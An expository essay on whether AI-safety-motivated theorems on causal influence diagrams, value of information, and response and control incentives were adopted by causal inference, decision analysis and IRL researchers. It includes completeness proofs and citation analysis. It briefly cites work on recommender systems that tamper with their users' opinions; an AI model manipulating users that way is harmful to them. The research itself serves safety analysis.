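# AI Safety Results in Causal Inference, Game Theory and Inverse Reinforcement Learning: What Those Fields Accepted

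## The borrowed formalisms and what counts as acceptance

AI safety research tries to prevent harm from AI systems, including systems that pursue goals their designers never intended. Some of this research is mathematical, and much of the mathematics comes from older fields. Causal inference studies how to learn about cause and effect from data. Game theory studies decision-makers whose results depend on each other's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning, uses someone's behavior to infer what they want. Safety researchers borrowed diagrams, games and models from these host fields and used them to prove new theorems.

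In causal inference, safety researchers produced tests to identify which observations can help a decision-maker and what the decision-maker has reason to respond to or control. They also studied decision-makers who forget, and proved that an agent able to cope with enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. In game theory, they extended the idea of a subgame to a newer kind of diagram, worked out how to pose causal questions about games, and studied programs that read each other's code before they play. In inverse reinforcement learning, they recast the problem as a game between a person and a robot with a common reward function, showed how much about a person's preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour, and analysed what goes wrong when the model of the person is inaccurate.

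All of these results are safety-motivated, meaning that their authors give AI safety as a reason for the work or did it within a safety research programme. A theorem can be correct and still change nothing in the field it draws on. Whether causal inference researchers, game theorists and IRL researchers took up these theorems has to be judged by who published, cited and used them.

### Reading independence off a diagram

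The causal work and much of the game theory start from the directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A DAG is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. Under a causal reading, each arrow runs from a cause to a direct effect. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

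A graphical criterion is a test that reads a property off a model's arrows alone, without any measured probabilities. Nearly all such criteria build on d-separation (the d is for "directional"), which determines when learning about one variable can be informative about another. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, a 1988 workshop paper reissued in 2013) explains it with a chain in which rain wets the pavement and the wet pavement makes John slip. Rain and slipping are associated, but observing the middle of the chain, the pavement, blocks it, so someone who already knows whether the pavement is wet learns nothing more about slipping from news of rain.

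In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. For example, rain wets the pavement and brings out umbrellas, so umbrellas predict wet pavement. Once you know whether it is raining, umbrellas no longer help predict whether the pavement is wet.

A collider, where two arrows meet, works the opposite way, in that the path is closed by default and observing the collider opens it. Suppose a broken pipe can also wet the pavement. Rain and broken pipes are unrelated, but checking the pavement opens the path between them. Say it rains on 30% of days, the pipe breaks on 10%, independently, and the pavement is wet exactly when at least one of the two has happened. Seeing that the pavement is wet then raises the probability of rain from 30% to 81%. Learning that the pipe is broken brings it back down to 30%, because the pipe already accounts for the water. Learning of a consequence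 of the wet pavement, such as somebody's broken leg, opens the path too.

A set of observed variables Z d-separates X from Y if Z blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider such that neither the middle variable nor any of its descendants is in Z.

D-separation is sound because whenever Z d-separates X from Y, the two are independent given Z in every probability distribution that fits the graph. It is also complete because whenever Z fails to separate them, they are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution. An open path does not create dependence in every model, since a drug might raise blood pressure by one route and lower it by exactly as much through another. In general, a graphical criterion is sound if a property is absent whenever the test rules it out, and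 complete if some model with that diagram has the property whenever the test does not rule it out.

Geiger and Pearl prove completeness by construction. For each independence that the test fails to confirm, they build a distribution that satisfies all the graph's assumptions but violates that independence. No test that uses only the arrows can therefore do better. *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (reissued in 2013) proves that completeness still holds when the distributions are restricted to ordinary probability tables over finitely many values, so the result does not depend on exotic distributions. Most completeness proofs in the safety literature work the same way, by drawing the diagram and then finding numbers that make the property appear.

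### Interventions, and why completeness is worth proving

A DAG with probabilities attached describes how variables are associated. To describe what would happen if someone changed one of them, causal inference uses the structural causal model, in which a function computes each variable from its parents and an independent noise term. Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines an intervention, written do(X = x), as a change to such a model that replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves everything else the same. In the street example above, seeing a wet pavement raises the probability of rain to 81%, but hosing the pavement down, do(pavement = wet), leaves it at 30%.

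Structural causal models can also answer counterfactual questions, such as whether John, who slipped, would still have slipped if someone had covered the pavement. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard procedure, which is to update the probabilities of the noise terms given what happened, make the intervention, and then compute the outcome in the altered model. Counterfactual questions require more information than questions about interventions, because two models can agree about the result of every experiment and still disagree about what would have happened to John.

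A central problem in causal inference is identifiability, which is whether one can compute the effect of an intervention from observational data when some variables are hidden. In 1995 Pearl gave three rules, the do-calculus, for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator into expressions without it. For a decade, a failed derivation could mean either that the effect was not identifiable or that the researcher had not found the right sequence of steps. In 2006 Shpitser and Pearl proved that if an effect is identifiable, some sequence of the rules will derive it. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, by Huang and Valtorta (2006, reissued in 2012), proved the same result. An analyst who knows that no derivation exists can stop looking and run an experiment, or accept stronger assumptions.

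Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, point out that nobody had formally defined completeness of the do-calculus. They supply a definition and confirm that the classic results meet it. They also show that the do-calculus is not complete when the available data can be any collection of observational and experimental distributions. In their counterexample, which has four observed variables and a hidden one, the joint distributions of three pairs determine that of a fourth pair, but no sequence of do-calculus rules derives it. Completeness therefore holds only for a stated problem, and each new problem needs its own proof. This gives safety researchers an opportunity to interest the causal inference community, which already values such proofs.

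### Decisions and games

Influence diagrams came from decision analysis, which helps people and organisations choose under uncertainty. In *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2006), their inventors, Howard, Matheson and colleagues, date the first use to 1973, when they were modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to work out the value of information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. A decision tree would have been too large because it needs a branch for every scenario. An influence diagram is a DAG with three sorts of node: chance nodes for uncertain events, decision nodes, and utility nodes for what the decision-maker cares about. An arrow into a decision node marks something the decision-maker knows when choosing.

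The original purpose, putting a value on information, still runs through the theory. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, and that rain has a probability of 30%. Without a forecast, carrying it is worth 8 and leaving it 7, so the best attainable expected utility is 8. With a perfect forecast one carries the umbrella only in the rain, for 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.4. The value of information is the difference, 1.4, and since it is positive the observation is material. In general, for an uncertain X, actions a and utility u, and with perfect information about X, it is

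Σₓ p(x) maxₐ u(a, x) − maxₐ Σₓ p(x) u(a, x),

which is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what they learn. (Decision analysts often quote the highest price worth paying instead, which gives the same number only for someone neutral about risk.) Poh and Horvitz, in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (reissued in 2013), used d-separation to find variables whose value must be zero, with no numbers at all. Theirs is host-field work of just the type that safety researchers later extended.

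The arrows between chance nodes in an ordinary influence diagram need not be causal. When they are, interventions are defined and the diagram is called a causal influence diagram. Safety researchers use this term heavily but did not coin it. Heckerman introduced diagrams under that name in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (reissued in 2013) to connect causal modelling with decision analysis, and he and Shachter developed the connection in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*. Decision analysts draw these diagrams to help people decide well, whereas Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw them to predict what a machine-learning system will do once trained to maximise some objective.

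An influence diagram with several decision-makers is called a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), which Koller and Milch developed as a compact way to represent and solve games. Its basic solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university before applying to a firm that sees the degree but not the temperament. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university lowers their payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from turning a hard worker away.

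Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. In one equilibrium, nobody studies and the firm hires everybody. In another, the firm hires only graduates, so everybody studies, including the lazy workers. The firm loses nothing by rejecting people without a degree, because none ever apply. An equilibrium can therefore depend on behaviour in situations that never arise. This is why game theorists have devised equilibrium refinements, which are extra conditions that rule out implausible equilibria, such as those that rely on threats nobody would carry out.

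### From behaviour back to reward

IRL borrows the Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over time. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, and an optimal policy maximizes its expected value.

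Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the reverse problem of recovering the reward from optimal behaviour. This problem has no unique answer, because doubling every reward does not change the optimal policies, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell knew this, and began by characterising all the reward functions that fit a given policy. When several reward functions would fit even unlimited data, the reward is only partially identifiable.

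The answer also depends on the behavioural model, the assumed rule by which a person's reward function produces their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three in common use. The simplest is that the demonstrator is optimal and takes only best actions. The Boltzmann-rational model allows mistakes and makes costly ones rarer. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. Then

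P(a in s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b and a larger β means fewer mistakes. With two actions whose values differ by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5.

Under the maximum causal entropy model, the demonstrator maximises the expected discounted sum of R + αH, where H is the entropy of the policy's choice in the current state, a measure of how random it is, and α sets its weight. The action probabilities again have the exponential form, but with a different Q. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator acts randomly now but evaluates actions as if it will act optimally later, whereas a maximum causal entropy demonstrator accounts for its future randomness. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a choice between a direct train route and one that is slightly faster if the traveller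 makes every connection. An optimal agent may take the faster route, but a person who knows they sometimes miss trains may well go direct, and the entropy term roughly captures that.

Real people fit none of these models exactly. The mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and the demonstrator's real behaviour is misspecification.

### Four levels of acceptance

People who were there can disagree about whether a field accepted an idea. In 2005 *Decision Analysis* published a two-part special issue on the history of the influence diagram. Boutilier (2005), in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, credited the diagrams with a "substantial impact" on AI research. Pearl, in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, judged that their original introduction had "only mild influence" on automated reasoning, because it lacked the formal underpinning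 that Bayesian networks later supplied. Both can be right, since Boutilier was considering AI work on decisions under uncertainty, along with less direct influences, while Pearl was considering how machines draw inferences. The word "influence" is too loose to settle whether a field accepted an idea, so it helps to divide it into four levels.

1. The host field published the result, in a journal, conference or workshop of its own.
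2. Outsiders cited it. An outsider is neither an author of the result, nor a regular co-author of its authors, nor someone writing about AI safety.
3. Outsiders used it or extended it: they applied the theorem, ran the method, generalised it or repaired it. This is outside uptake.
4. The field's surveys, textbooks or software include it.

These levels need not come in order, so the lack of a publication is weak evidence that a result was rejected if people already use it. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, notes that the founding paper on influence diagrams, a 1981 technical report, did not appear in the archival literature until the 2005 special issue. By then analysts had been using the diagrams for some thirty years.

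Citation without use is much more common, so a citation count cannot stand in for the other levels. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked researchers who had published papers in 2015 how much particular references had influenced their research choices. They collected 17,154 ratings from 9,380 researchers. In 54% of the ratings the influence was minor or very minor, where "very minor" meant that the paper would have been much the same without the reference. These are self-reports, and some researchers will forget or understate an influence, but nobody else is better placed to know. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019), in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, reviewed 41 studies that mostly used other methods, such as reading the text around each citation, and also found that only a small percentage of citations are influential.

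Citations are weaker evidence of influence for little-known theorems. In the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, the estimated chance that a reference had a major influence was 6.2% if the cited work had a single citation, 15.6% if it had 1,000 and 20.6% if it had 10,000. A safety-motivated theorem with a few dozen citations is near the bottom of that range, so its citation count probably overstates its influence.

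Whether a citation crosses disciplines also seems to affect how the cited work is used. Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco (2026), in *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?*, labelled the purpose of 950 citations in papers that combine language technology with social science. The citing papers directly used the cited method or tool in 21% of citations within their own discipline (115 of 537) and 13% of citations to other disciplines (54 of 413). Citations that supplied the basis for the new work were about as common to other disciplines (11%) as within the same one (8%). In that literature, then, ideas cross disciplines more readily than tools. The study covers one area of research and its annotators agreed with each other only moderately, but the finding is relevant here because theorems and algorithms are mostly tools.

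### What distorts the reading

A small group of people can make a result look widely used. Everitt and colleagues list six works in which causal influence diagrams had already proved helpful. Everitt is an author of three of them, and the other three are about AI safety, so as of 2021 the list showed no uptake by independent researchers outside AI safety. Some of the same people also publish across host fields. Everitt and Carey both worked on the paper on causality in games by Hammond and colleagues, as did Alessandro Abate, who wrote the work on IRL with Skalse. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026) describes a tool that separates citations by co-authors and departmental colleagues from those by independent researchers, but someone still has to read the independent work to find out whether it is about AI safety.

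When researchers reach similar results independently, one group can appear to have influenced the other. Two separate proofs that the do-calculus is complete appeared in the same year. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that, while they were working on causal games, other researchers were exploring relational causal models with cycles, the type of model that those games give rise to. If a game theorist later publishes something close to a safety researcher's theorem, it counts as uptake only if the later paper uses the theorem in a definition, a proof or an experiment.

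What acceptance shows also depends on the venue. Geiger and Pearl presented their completeness theorem at the Workshop on Uncertainty in AI, a specialised meeting whose audience worked on such graphs, so acceptance there had a fairly clear meaning. Hammond and colleagues published in *Artificial Intelligence*, a respectable journal that covers the whole discipline, so publication there shows little about what game theorists think. Acceptance at a general AI conference is even harder to interpret, because these conferences serve dozens of fields and a paper's referees may come from any of them.

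IRL has almost no distinction between the field's own venues and general ones. Ng and Russell's founding paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and most IRL researchers publish at general conferences. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, was published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose conference covers all of AI. Publication is therefore weaker evidence of acceptance in IRL than in causal inference or game theory, and more of the evidence has to come from citation, use and surveys.

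## When an observation can be valuable: completeness proofs for influence diagrams

Before putting any probabilities into an influence diagram, a decision analyst can ask which observations the decision-maker may safely ignore. Ignoring them saves work, because a strategy is a table that specifies a choice for every combination of facts the decision-maker might know, and each superfluous observation multiplies the table's size. Shachter, in *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (1999, reissued in 2013), works through an example with three decisions. By the last decision, the decision-maker knows the values of five variables, but only one of them matters. If every variable has two values, dropping the other four cuts the table from 32 rows to 2.

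By 2000, researchers on influence diagrams had a graphical test for ruling out observations that cannot be valuable, and a proof that the test was sound. They had no valid proof that it was complete, meaning that every observation it does not rule out is valuable in some model with that diagram. Everitt and colleagues proved completeness for diagrams with a single decision in 2021. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proved it for a large class of diagrams with several decisions.

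### The test and its soundness

Howard defined the value of information in 1966 by comparing two versions of the same decision problem. For a variable X and a decision D, it is

max_π E_π[U, with the arrow X → D] − max_π E_π[U, without that arrow],

where U is the total of all the utility nodes and π is a policy, which contains one decision rule for each decision. X must not be a descendant of D, because nobody can observe the result of a choice before making it. As before, an observation is material if the difference is positive. The formula for the umbrella problem in the previous section is the special case with one decision and no other observations.

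Poh and Horvitz proved that if X d-separates Y from the utility, and neither is a descendant of the decision, then observing Y is never worth more than observing X. In the umbrella problem, where certain knowledge of the weather is worth 1.4, a forecast that is right 90% of the time, rain or shine, is worth 1.02. Hearing that forecast from a neighbour who misreports it one time in ten is worth 0.72. The ranking holds for any probabilities and utilities, so an analyst can use it before specifying them, for instance to decide which part of a model to refine first.

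The test for what a decision-maker can ignore altogether also relies on d-separation. Write Pa(D) for the parents of D, which are the things the decision-maker knows, and U_D for the utility nodes downstream of D, which are the only ones the decision can affect. An observation X is nonrequisite for D if

X ⊥ U_D | (Pa(D) ∪ {D}) \ {X},

that is, if D and its other parents d-separate X from every downstream utility. Otherwise X is requisite. Someone who can see through the window that it is raining has no use for a forecast, and the test confirms this, because the only path from the forecast to the utility runs through the rain.

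The proof of soundness is short. Suppose X is nonrequisite, and let o stand for everything else the decision-maker knows. Then the downstream utility is independent of X given o and the chosen action d, so E[U_D | o, x, d] = E[U_D | o, d] for every value x. The same action therefore maximises expected downstream utility for every x, and the decision does not affect the other utilities. The decision-maker can therefore ignore X without losing expected utility. Everitt and colleagues credit earlier soundness proofs to Fagiuoli and Zaffalon, to Lauritzen and Nilsson, and to Shachter, all from the host field.

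### Why dependence is not enough

Researchers in the field wanted to find exactly the right set of observations, and they corrected one another's work on it. Nielsen and Jensen, in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (1999, reissued in 2013), showed that an algorithm Shachter had published a year earlier could retain an observation with no bearing on the decision. The observation was informative about a utility, but that utility had no influence on the best choice. Also in 1999, Shachter described his older algorithm as conservative and gave a tighter one. It goes through the decisions in reverse order, finds the requisite observations for each, and replaces the decision with a chance node that has only those observations as parents.

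Nielsen and Jensen also had a practical reason to want completeness. An ordinary influence diagram requires the analyst to put all the decisions in a fixed order, which is often artificial. If a test result cannot affect a particular decision, the analyst can leave open whether the result arrives before or after that decision. Nielsen and Jensen wanted software that would check whether a partly ordered diagram was ambiguous and, if so, help the user repair it. A test that was sound but not complete could have raised false alarms. Nielsen and Jensen announced a complete algorithm.

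The completeness of d-separation is not enough to prove that a requisite observation X can be valuable. If X is requisite, some path between X and a downstream utility is open, so in some model with that diagram the utility depends on X. But as Everitt and colleagues point out, dependence is too weak. An observation has value only if it can change which action is best, and X might change only the spread of the utility. For example, a gamble that pays +1 or −1 with equal chances if X is heads, and +10 or −10 with equal chances if X is tails, has an average of zero either way. Or X might change the average equally for every action. Someone who gets a bonus of 100 on heads, whatever they do, has an expected utility that depends on the coin, but seeing the coin does not help them choose.

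Nielsen and Jensen's proof has a gap. They call a variable required for a decision if, in some model with the given diagram, the optimal strategy depends on it. Their rules find such variables by looking for open paths to a relevant utility, either directly or through later decisions. To justify the direct rule, they argue that X is required whenever the distribution of the variables feeding into that utility varies with X. This shows that the distribution depends on X, but not that the optimal strategy does. For some small diagrams, they give full tables of numbers in which the best choice changes with the observation. They then generalise in words to arbitrary diagrams, and their proof of this half of the theorem is one sentence that refers back to the examples.

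Everitt and colleagues also object to the criterion as Nielsen and Jensen wrote it. It conditions on everything the decision-maker has observed, including X, and conditioning on X blocks every path from X. This looks like a slip, and removing X from the conditioning set fixes it. The step from dependence to value was a real gap in the argument, and closing it required a construction that works for every diagram.

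### One decision

In the simplest game where information matters, X is a fair coin toss, the decision-maker chooses D = 0 or D = 1, and the utility is 1 if D matches X and 0 otherwise. A decision-maker who sees the coin can match it every time and get 1, while one who doesn't see it gets 0.5 on average whatever they choose, so the observation is worth 0.5.

The completeness proof builds this game into every diagram in which X is requisite. Van Merwijk and colleagues use the name "control path" for a directed path from D to a utility node U, which must exist because U is downstream of D. Their "info path" is an open path between X and U, which must exist because X is requisite. Each variable on the control path copies the one before it, so U receives the value of D. If the arrows on the info path all point from X towards U, the variables there copy X in the same way. U then equals 1 if the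 two incoming values match, so the decision-maker is playing the coin game.

The info path may instead contain colliders. Since the path is open, the decision-maker must observe each collider or something downstream of it. Each collider therefore has a directed path to D, called an obs path, that passes through one of those observations. Copying values no longer works, because a collider has two inputs.

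A referee tosses two fair coins, X and Q, and announces only whether they differ (O). The decision-maker's utility, U, is 1 for naming Q correctly and 0 otherwise. The info path is X → O ← Q → U, with a collider at O. The announcement alone is useless, because "they differ" is equally likely whether Q is heads or tails. X alone is useless too, because the coins are independent. But anyone who knows both X and O can work out Q. So when the announcement is already available, seeing X raises the expected utility from 0.5 to 1, even though X has no effect on the utility.

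In symbols, the announcement is the exclusive-or of the two coins, O = X ⊕ Q, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. The decision-maker recovers Q as X ⊕ O. The trick extends to any number of colliders. Each collider takes the exclusive-or of the bits that reach it, and the decision-maker who knows X computes

X ⊕ O¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Oⁿ = Q,

where Q is now the bit at the fork nearest to U. Without X, all the announcements together leave Q at fifty-fifty. This is how a one-time pad works in cryptography, with X as the key. Everitt and colleagues write the bits as +1 and −1 and multiply them, which is the same operation in another notation.

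In a diagram with one decision, X can have positive value for D if and only if X is requisite once the arrow X → D is in place. The models in the proof are contrived, but completeness requires only that one exist for each diagram.

### Several decisions

A decision-maker who faces a series of decisions may forget things between them. Nilsson and Lauritzen's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (2000, reissued in 2013) uses limited-memory influence diagrams, in which an arrow runs from a variable into a decision only if the decision-maker knows the variable's value at the time. In one example, a vet gives a pig a fallible test for a disease once a month, then decides whether to treat it. In the fourth month the breeder sells the pig, at a higher expected price if it is healthy. The breeder keeps no records of individual pigs, so each treatment decision depends only on that month's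 test result.

Forgetting makes such problems hard to solve. The likely benefit of a treatment in the third month depends on which rule the vet followed in the first two. If the vet has been treating every pig, a positive result is more likely to be a false alarm than if the vet has treated none. One therefore cannot optimise any of the three decision rules without knowing the other two.

A diagram is soluble if this difficulty does not arise. Formally, each decision Dⁱ gets an extra parent Πⁱ that represents the choice of decision rule. The diagram is soluble if the decisions can be ordered so that, for every i, Dⁱ and its parents d-separate the rule nodes of all earlier decisions from the utilities downstream of Dⁱ. One can then optimise the last decision first, treat it as a fixed chance node, and work backwards. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved that a diagram is soluble whenever the decision-maker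 remembers everything, so full records would make the pig problem soluble. Some diagrams with forgetting are also soluble, so the class is wider than the one analysts traditionally studied.

With several decisions, one round of the nonrequisite test may not be enough. Nilsson and Lauritzen give an example with four decisions and full memory. At the fourth decision, the choices made at the first and third are nonrequisite, so the arrows from those decisions to the fourth can be removed. Removing the arrow from the third decision to the fourth leaves only one utility node downstream of the third. The first choice is irrelevant to that utility given what else is known at the third decision, so the arrow from the first decision to the third can also be removed. Computing the solution from the reduced diagram requires joint tables over at most four variables, compared with six for an older method.

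Removing nonrequisite arrows until none is left always produces the same diagram, the minimal reduction, regardless of the order of removal. One pass through the decisions in reverse order is enough to reach it. Nilsson and Lauritzen showed that an optimal strategy for the minimal reduction of a soluble diagram is also optimal for the original, so applying the test repeatedly is sound.

Van Merwijk and colleagues added the converse. Their Theorem 7 states that, in a soluble diagram with an arrow from a chance node X to a decision D, X has strictly positive value for D in some model with that diagram if and only if the arrow remains in the minimal reduction. To test an observation the decision-maker does not yet have, one adds the arrow and applies the same criterion, provided the enlarged diagram is still soluble.

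### How the second proof works

The single-decision construction fails when a later decision can do what the earlier one is meant to do. Suppose D should match the coin X, but D affects the utility only through a later decision D′, whose maker also sees X. The first decision-maker could copy the coin and the second could pass that value on, or the first could always choose 0 and the second could report the coin. The expected utility is 1 either way, so seeing X has no value for the first decision-maker.

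Van Merwijk and colleagues repair this by giving the later decision-maker a task that requires the earlier one's cooperation. The smallest version of their construction can be pictured as two boxes, each containing a random bit. The first decision-maker opens one box. The second sees which box is open and what it contains, then names a box and states a bit. The pair earn 1 if the stated bit is correct for the named box, and another 1 if the named box is the one that the coin X picked out.

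If the first decision-maker sees the coin, they open the box it picked, the second reports the contents, and the pair earn 2. If the first decision-maker doesn't see the coin, they open the wrong box half the time. The second decision-maker, who does know the coin, can then at best name the right box and guess its contents, which earns 1.5 on average. Overall the pair expect 1.75, so seeing X is worth 0.25 to the first decision-maker. The box named at the end is evidence of which box was opened at the start, so the payoff can reward the first decision for matching the coin.

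The proof for an arbitrary number of decisions builds a tree of systems, with the system for X → D at its root. Each system consists of the control path, info path and obs paths that make one observation valuable to one decision. If a path in the root system passes through a later decision, the arrow into that decision gets its own system, whose paths may pass through still later decisions. In a soluble diagram, each new system belongs to a decision further downstream, so the process ends.

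The systems can overlap, so one variable might have to be a coin in one game and an announcement in another. To avoid this, van Merwijk and colleagues enlarge the diagram, giving each variable a separate copy for every role it plays. They build the model on the enlarged diagram and then merge the copies. If Y has two copies that each hold one bit, the merged Y holds the pair of bits. For a utility node, the values of the copies are summed.

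Folding works only if it leaves the decision-makers with exactly the information they had before. An influence-diagram homomorphism is a map from the enlarged diagram to the original one that guarantees this, by four conditions:

1. Each node maps to a node of the same type.
2. The two ends of each arrow map either to the ends of an arrow in the original or to a single node.
3. Wherever the original has an arrow from N into a decision D, every copy of N has an arrow into every copy of D.
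4. An arrow joins any two copies of the same decision.

The copies of a decision therefore have the same observations, and each later copy can take account of the earlier ones, just as one person can coordinate several choices made at once. Every policy in the enlarged model corresponds to exactly one policy in the folded model, with the same expected utility. So if X is valuable in the enlarged model, it is also valuable in the folded one.

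After the copying, van Merwijk and colleagues delete the arrows that no system uses, except those into decisions. They then show that the utility a decision earns in its own game depends only on information from within that game, so the answer cannot arrive by another route. The rest of the proof is backward induction. The final decision can earn its full payoff only by passing on what it observes. Given that it does so, the same holds for the decision before it, and so on back to D, which must reproduce X and cannot do so reliably unless the decision-maker sees X.

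### Remembering one's own decisions

Theorem 7 covers only observations of chance nodes. The test is not complete for the memory of a past decision, as the diagram with arrows D → D′, D → U and D′ → U shows. The arrow D → D′ passes the test because D has its own arrow into U. But remembering D never has any value, because whatever the utilities are, some pair of choices is best, and a decision-maker can plan in advance to make both. For example, if the utility is 1 for choosing the same number twice, the decision-maker can plan to choose 0 both times.

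The exception depends on how one decides whether an observation matters. Nielsen and Jensen ask whether the best choice varies with the observed value, and here it does, since the best reply to 0 is 0 and the best reply to 1 is 1. Under Howard's definition, an observation has value if the decision-maker would do worse without it, and someone who keeps to the plan would not.

Nielsen and Jensen seem to have been right about chance nodes. Nilsson and Lauritzen report that the older method picks out the same requisite observations as theirs when the decision-maker forgets nothing. Theorem 7 therefore confirms the set of observations that Nielsen and Jensen identified 23 years earlier with an incomplete proof.

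Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the theorem to a robot that works under supervision. At each step a human suggests an action, and the robot observes only that suggestion. Every arrow from a suggestion to an action is requisite, so the suggestions can be valuable to the robot. This formalizes an earlier informal claim by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a robot can learn about its reward from a human's orders. The result guarantees only that the suggestions are valuable in some model with this diagram. Whether a particular robot benefits from them depends on the probabilities and rewards in its model.

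### Reception among decision analysts and graphical-model researchers

The question came from the host field. Nielsen and Jensen, and Nilsson and Lauritzen, published at the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, where many specialists in graphical models present their work. Both completeness theorems appeared instead at the general conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which lists the paper by Everitt and colleagues under safety, robustness and trustworthiness, and the one by van Merwijk and colleagues under reasoning under uncertainty. Reasoning under uncertainty is the host field's own subject, so its referees may well have known the earlier literature, but the paper was still not published in a host-field venue.

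The motive was safety in both cases. According to Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Carey and Everitt founded a working group in late 2020 to study incentives with causal models and apply the results to AI safety. FHI's list of the group's publications begins with the 2021 paper.

Some host-field researchers proved the result too, which is the best evidence that they cared about it. Everitt and colleagues report that Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, and then Lee and Bareinboim, independently discovered the single-decision completeness theorem in 2020, after Everitt's group had posted a preprint. Bareinboim works on causal inference, and he and Lee went on to develop a criterion for decision-makers who forget. By the standard set out in the previous section, this is parallel discovery. It shows that the theorem was valuable, but the safety researchers did not influence the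 others' work.

Evidence of use points back towards AI safety. In 2022 van Merwijk and colleagues listed the analyses that had employed value of information and related concepts. Leaving aside *Agent Incentives* itself, the list has nine works, and Everitt or Carey is an author of five of them. That leaves four:

| Work | Subject | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Holtman (2020) | Safety of artificial general intelligence | AI safety |
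| Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) | Artificial general intelligence without ambitions for power | AI safety |
| Armstrong, Orseau and colleagues (2020) | Pitfalls in learning a reward function | AI safety; shares an author, Legg, with *Agent Incentives* |
| Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) | Recommender systems that tamper with their users | Closest to an outside use, but van Merwijk and colleagues count it as safety analysis |

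None of the nine is a work of decision analysis. Several predate the published theorems, so they share the theorems' concepts but may not use the completeness results. The list covers nothing after 2022. Still, its compilers wanted to show that the subject was useful, so they had good reason to include a decision analyst's application if they knew of one.

The theorems also change little for analysts. Someone solving an influence diagram wants to remove as many arrows as possible, and Nilsson and Lauritzen published the procedure for that in 2000. If the test had left in a few useless arrows, the answers would still have been correct, but the computation would have been slower. Completeness guarantees that no other test of the arrows could remove more observations of chance nodes, which is good to know but doesn't change the code. Nielsen and Jensen's software for partly ordered diagrams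 did need completeness, but they had already assumed it.

Safety researchers often use the test the other way round, to find out whether an AI system could gain from information its designers would rather it ignored. If the test were only sound, a better test might remove an arrow that survived this one. Completeness rules that out, which explains why the result was finally proved by people who wanted to predict what information AI systems would use. They also added the test for several decisions to PyCID, their open-source library, which had previously handled only one.

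*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) builds on the soluble case, which it treats as settled, and examines which observations can matter when the decision-maker has forgotten important ones. It proves that some of the conditions in a proposed test for such problems are necessary, meaning that an observation can be material when they fail. The paper extends Theorem 7, but Carey is a co-author, so it does not show that outside researchers have taken up the result.

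## Response and control incentives: new concepts with graphical tests

Safety researchers took value of information, and most of its theory, from decision analysts. The concept doesn't cover some things an AI system's designer may need to know. A university might ask whether its admissions software will treat applicants differently by race even if the software never sees anyone's race. A social media company might ask whether its recommendation algorithm has an incentive to change users' opinions. Everitt and colleagues introduced two concepts for such cases, the response incentive and the instrumental control incentive. They proved a sound and complete graphical criterion for each, and for an older concept, value of control.

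### What an optimal decision reacts to

In the university example, software predicts each applicant's grade from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attends, the school affects their education, and education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these. The software's utility is its accuracy.

A policy responds to a variable X if an intervention on X would sometimes change the decision. Formally, there must be some value x and some setting ε of the noise terms for which

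D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε),

where D_x is the decision under do(X = x). There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. A diagram admits a response incentive if some model with that diagram has one.

Suppose students from one school average 70 and students from another average 60, and the software minimises squared error. Its best predictions are then 70 and 60. If an intervention on an applicant's race would change which school they attended, it would also change their prediction by 10 points. The software therefore has a response incentive on race, although race is not an input.

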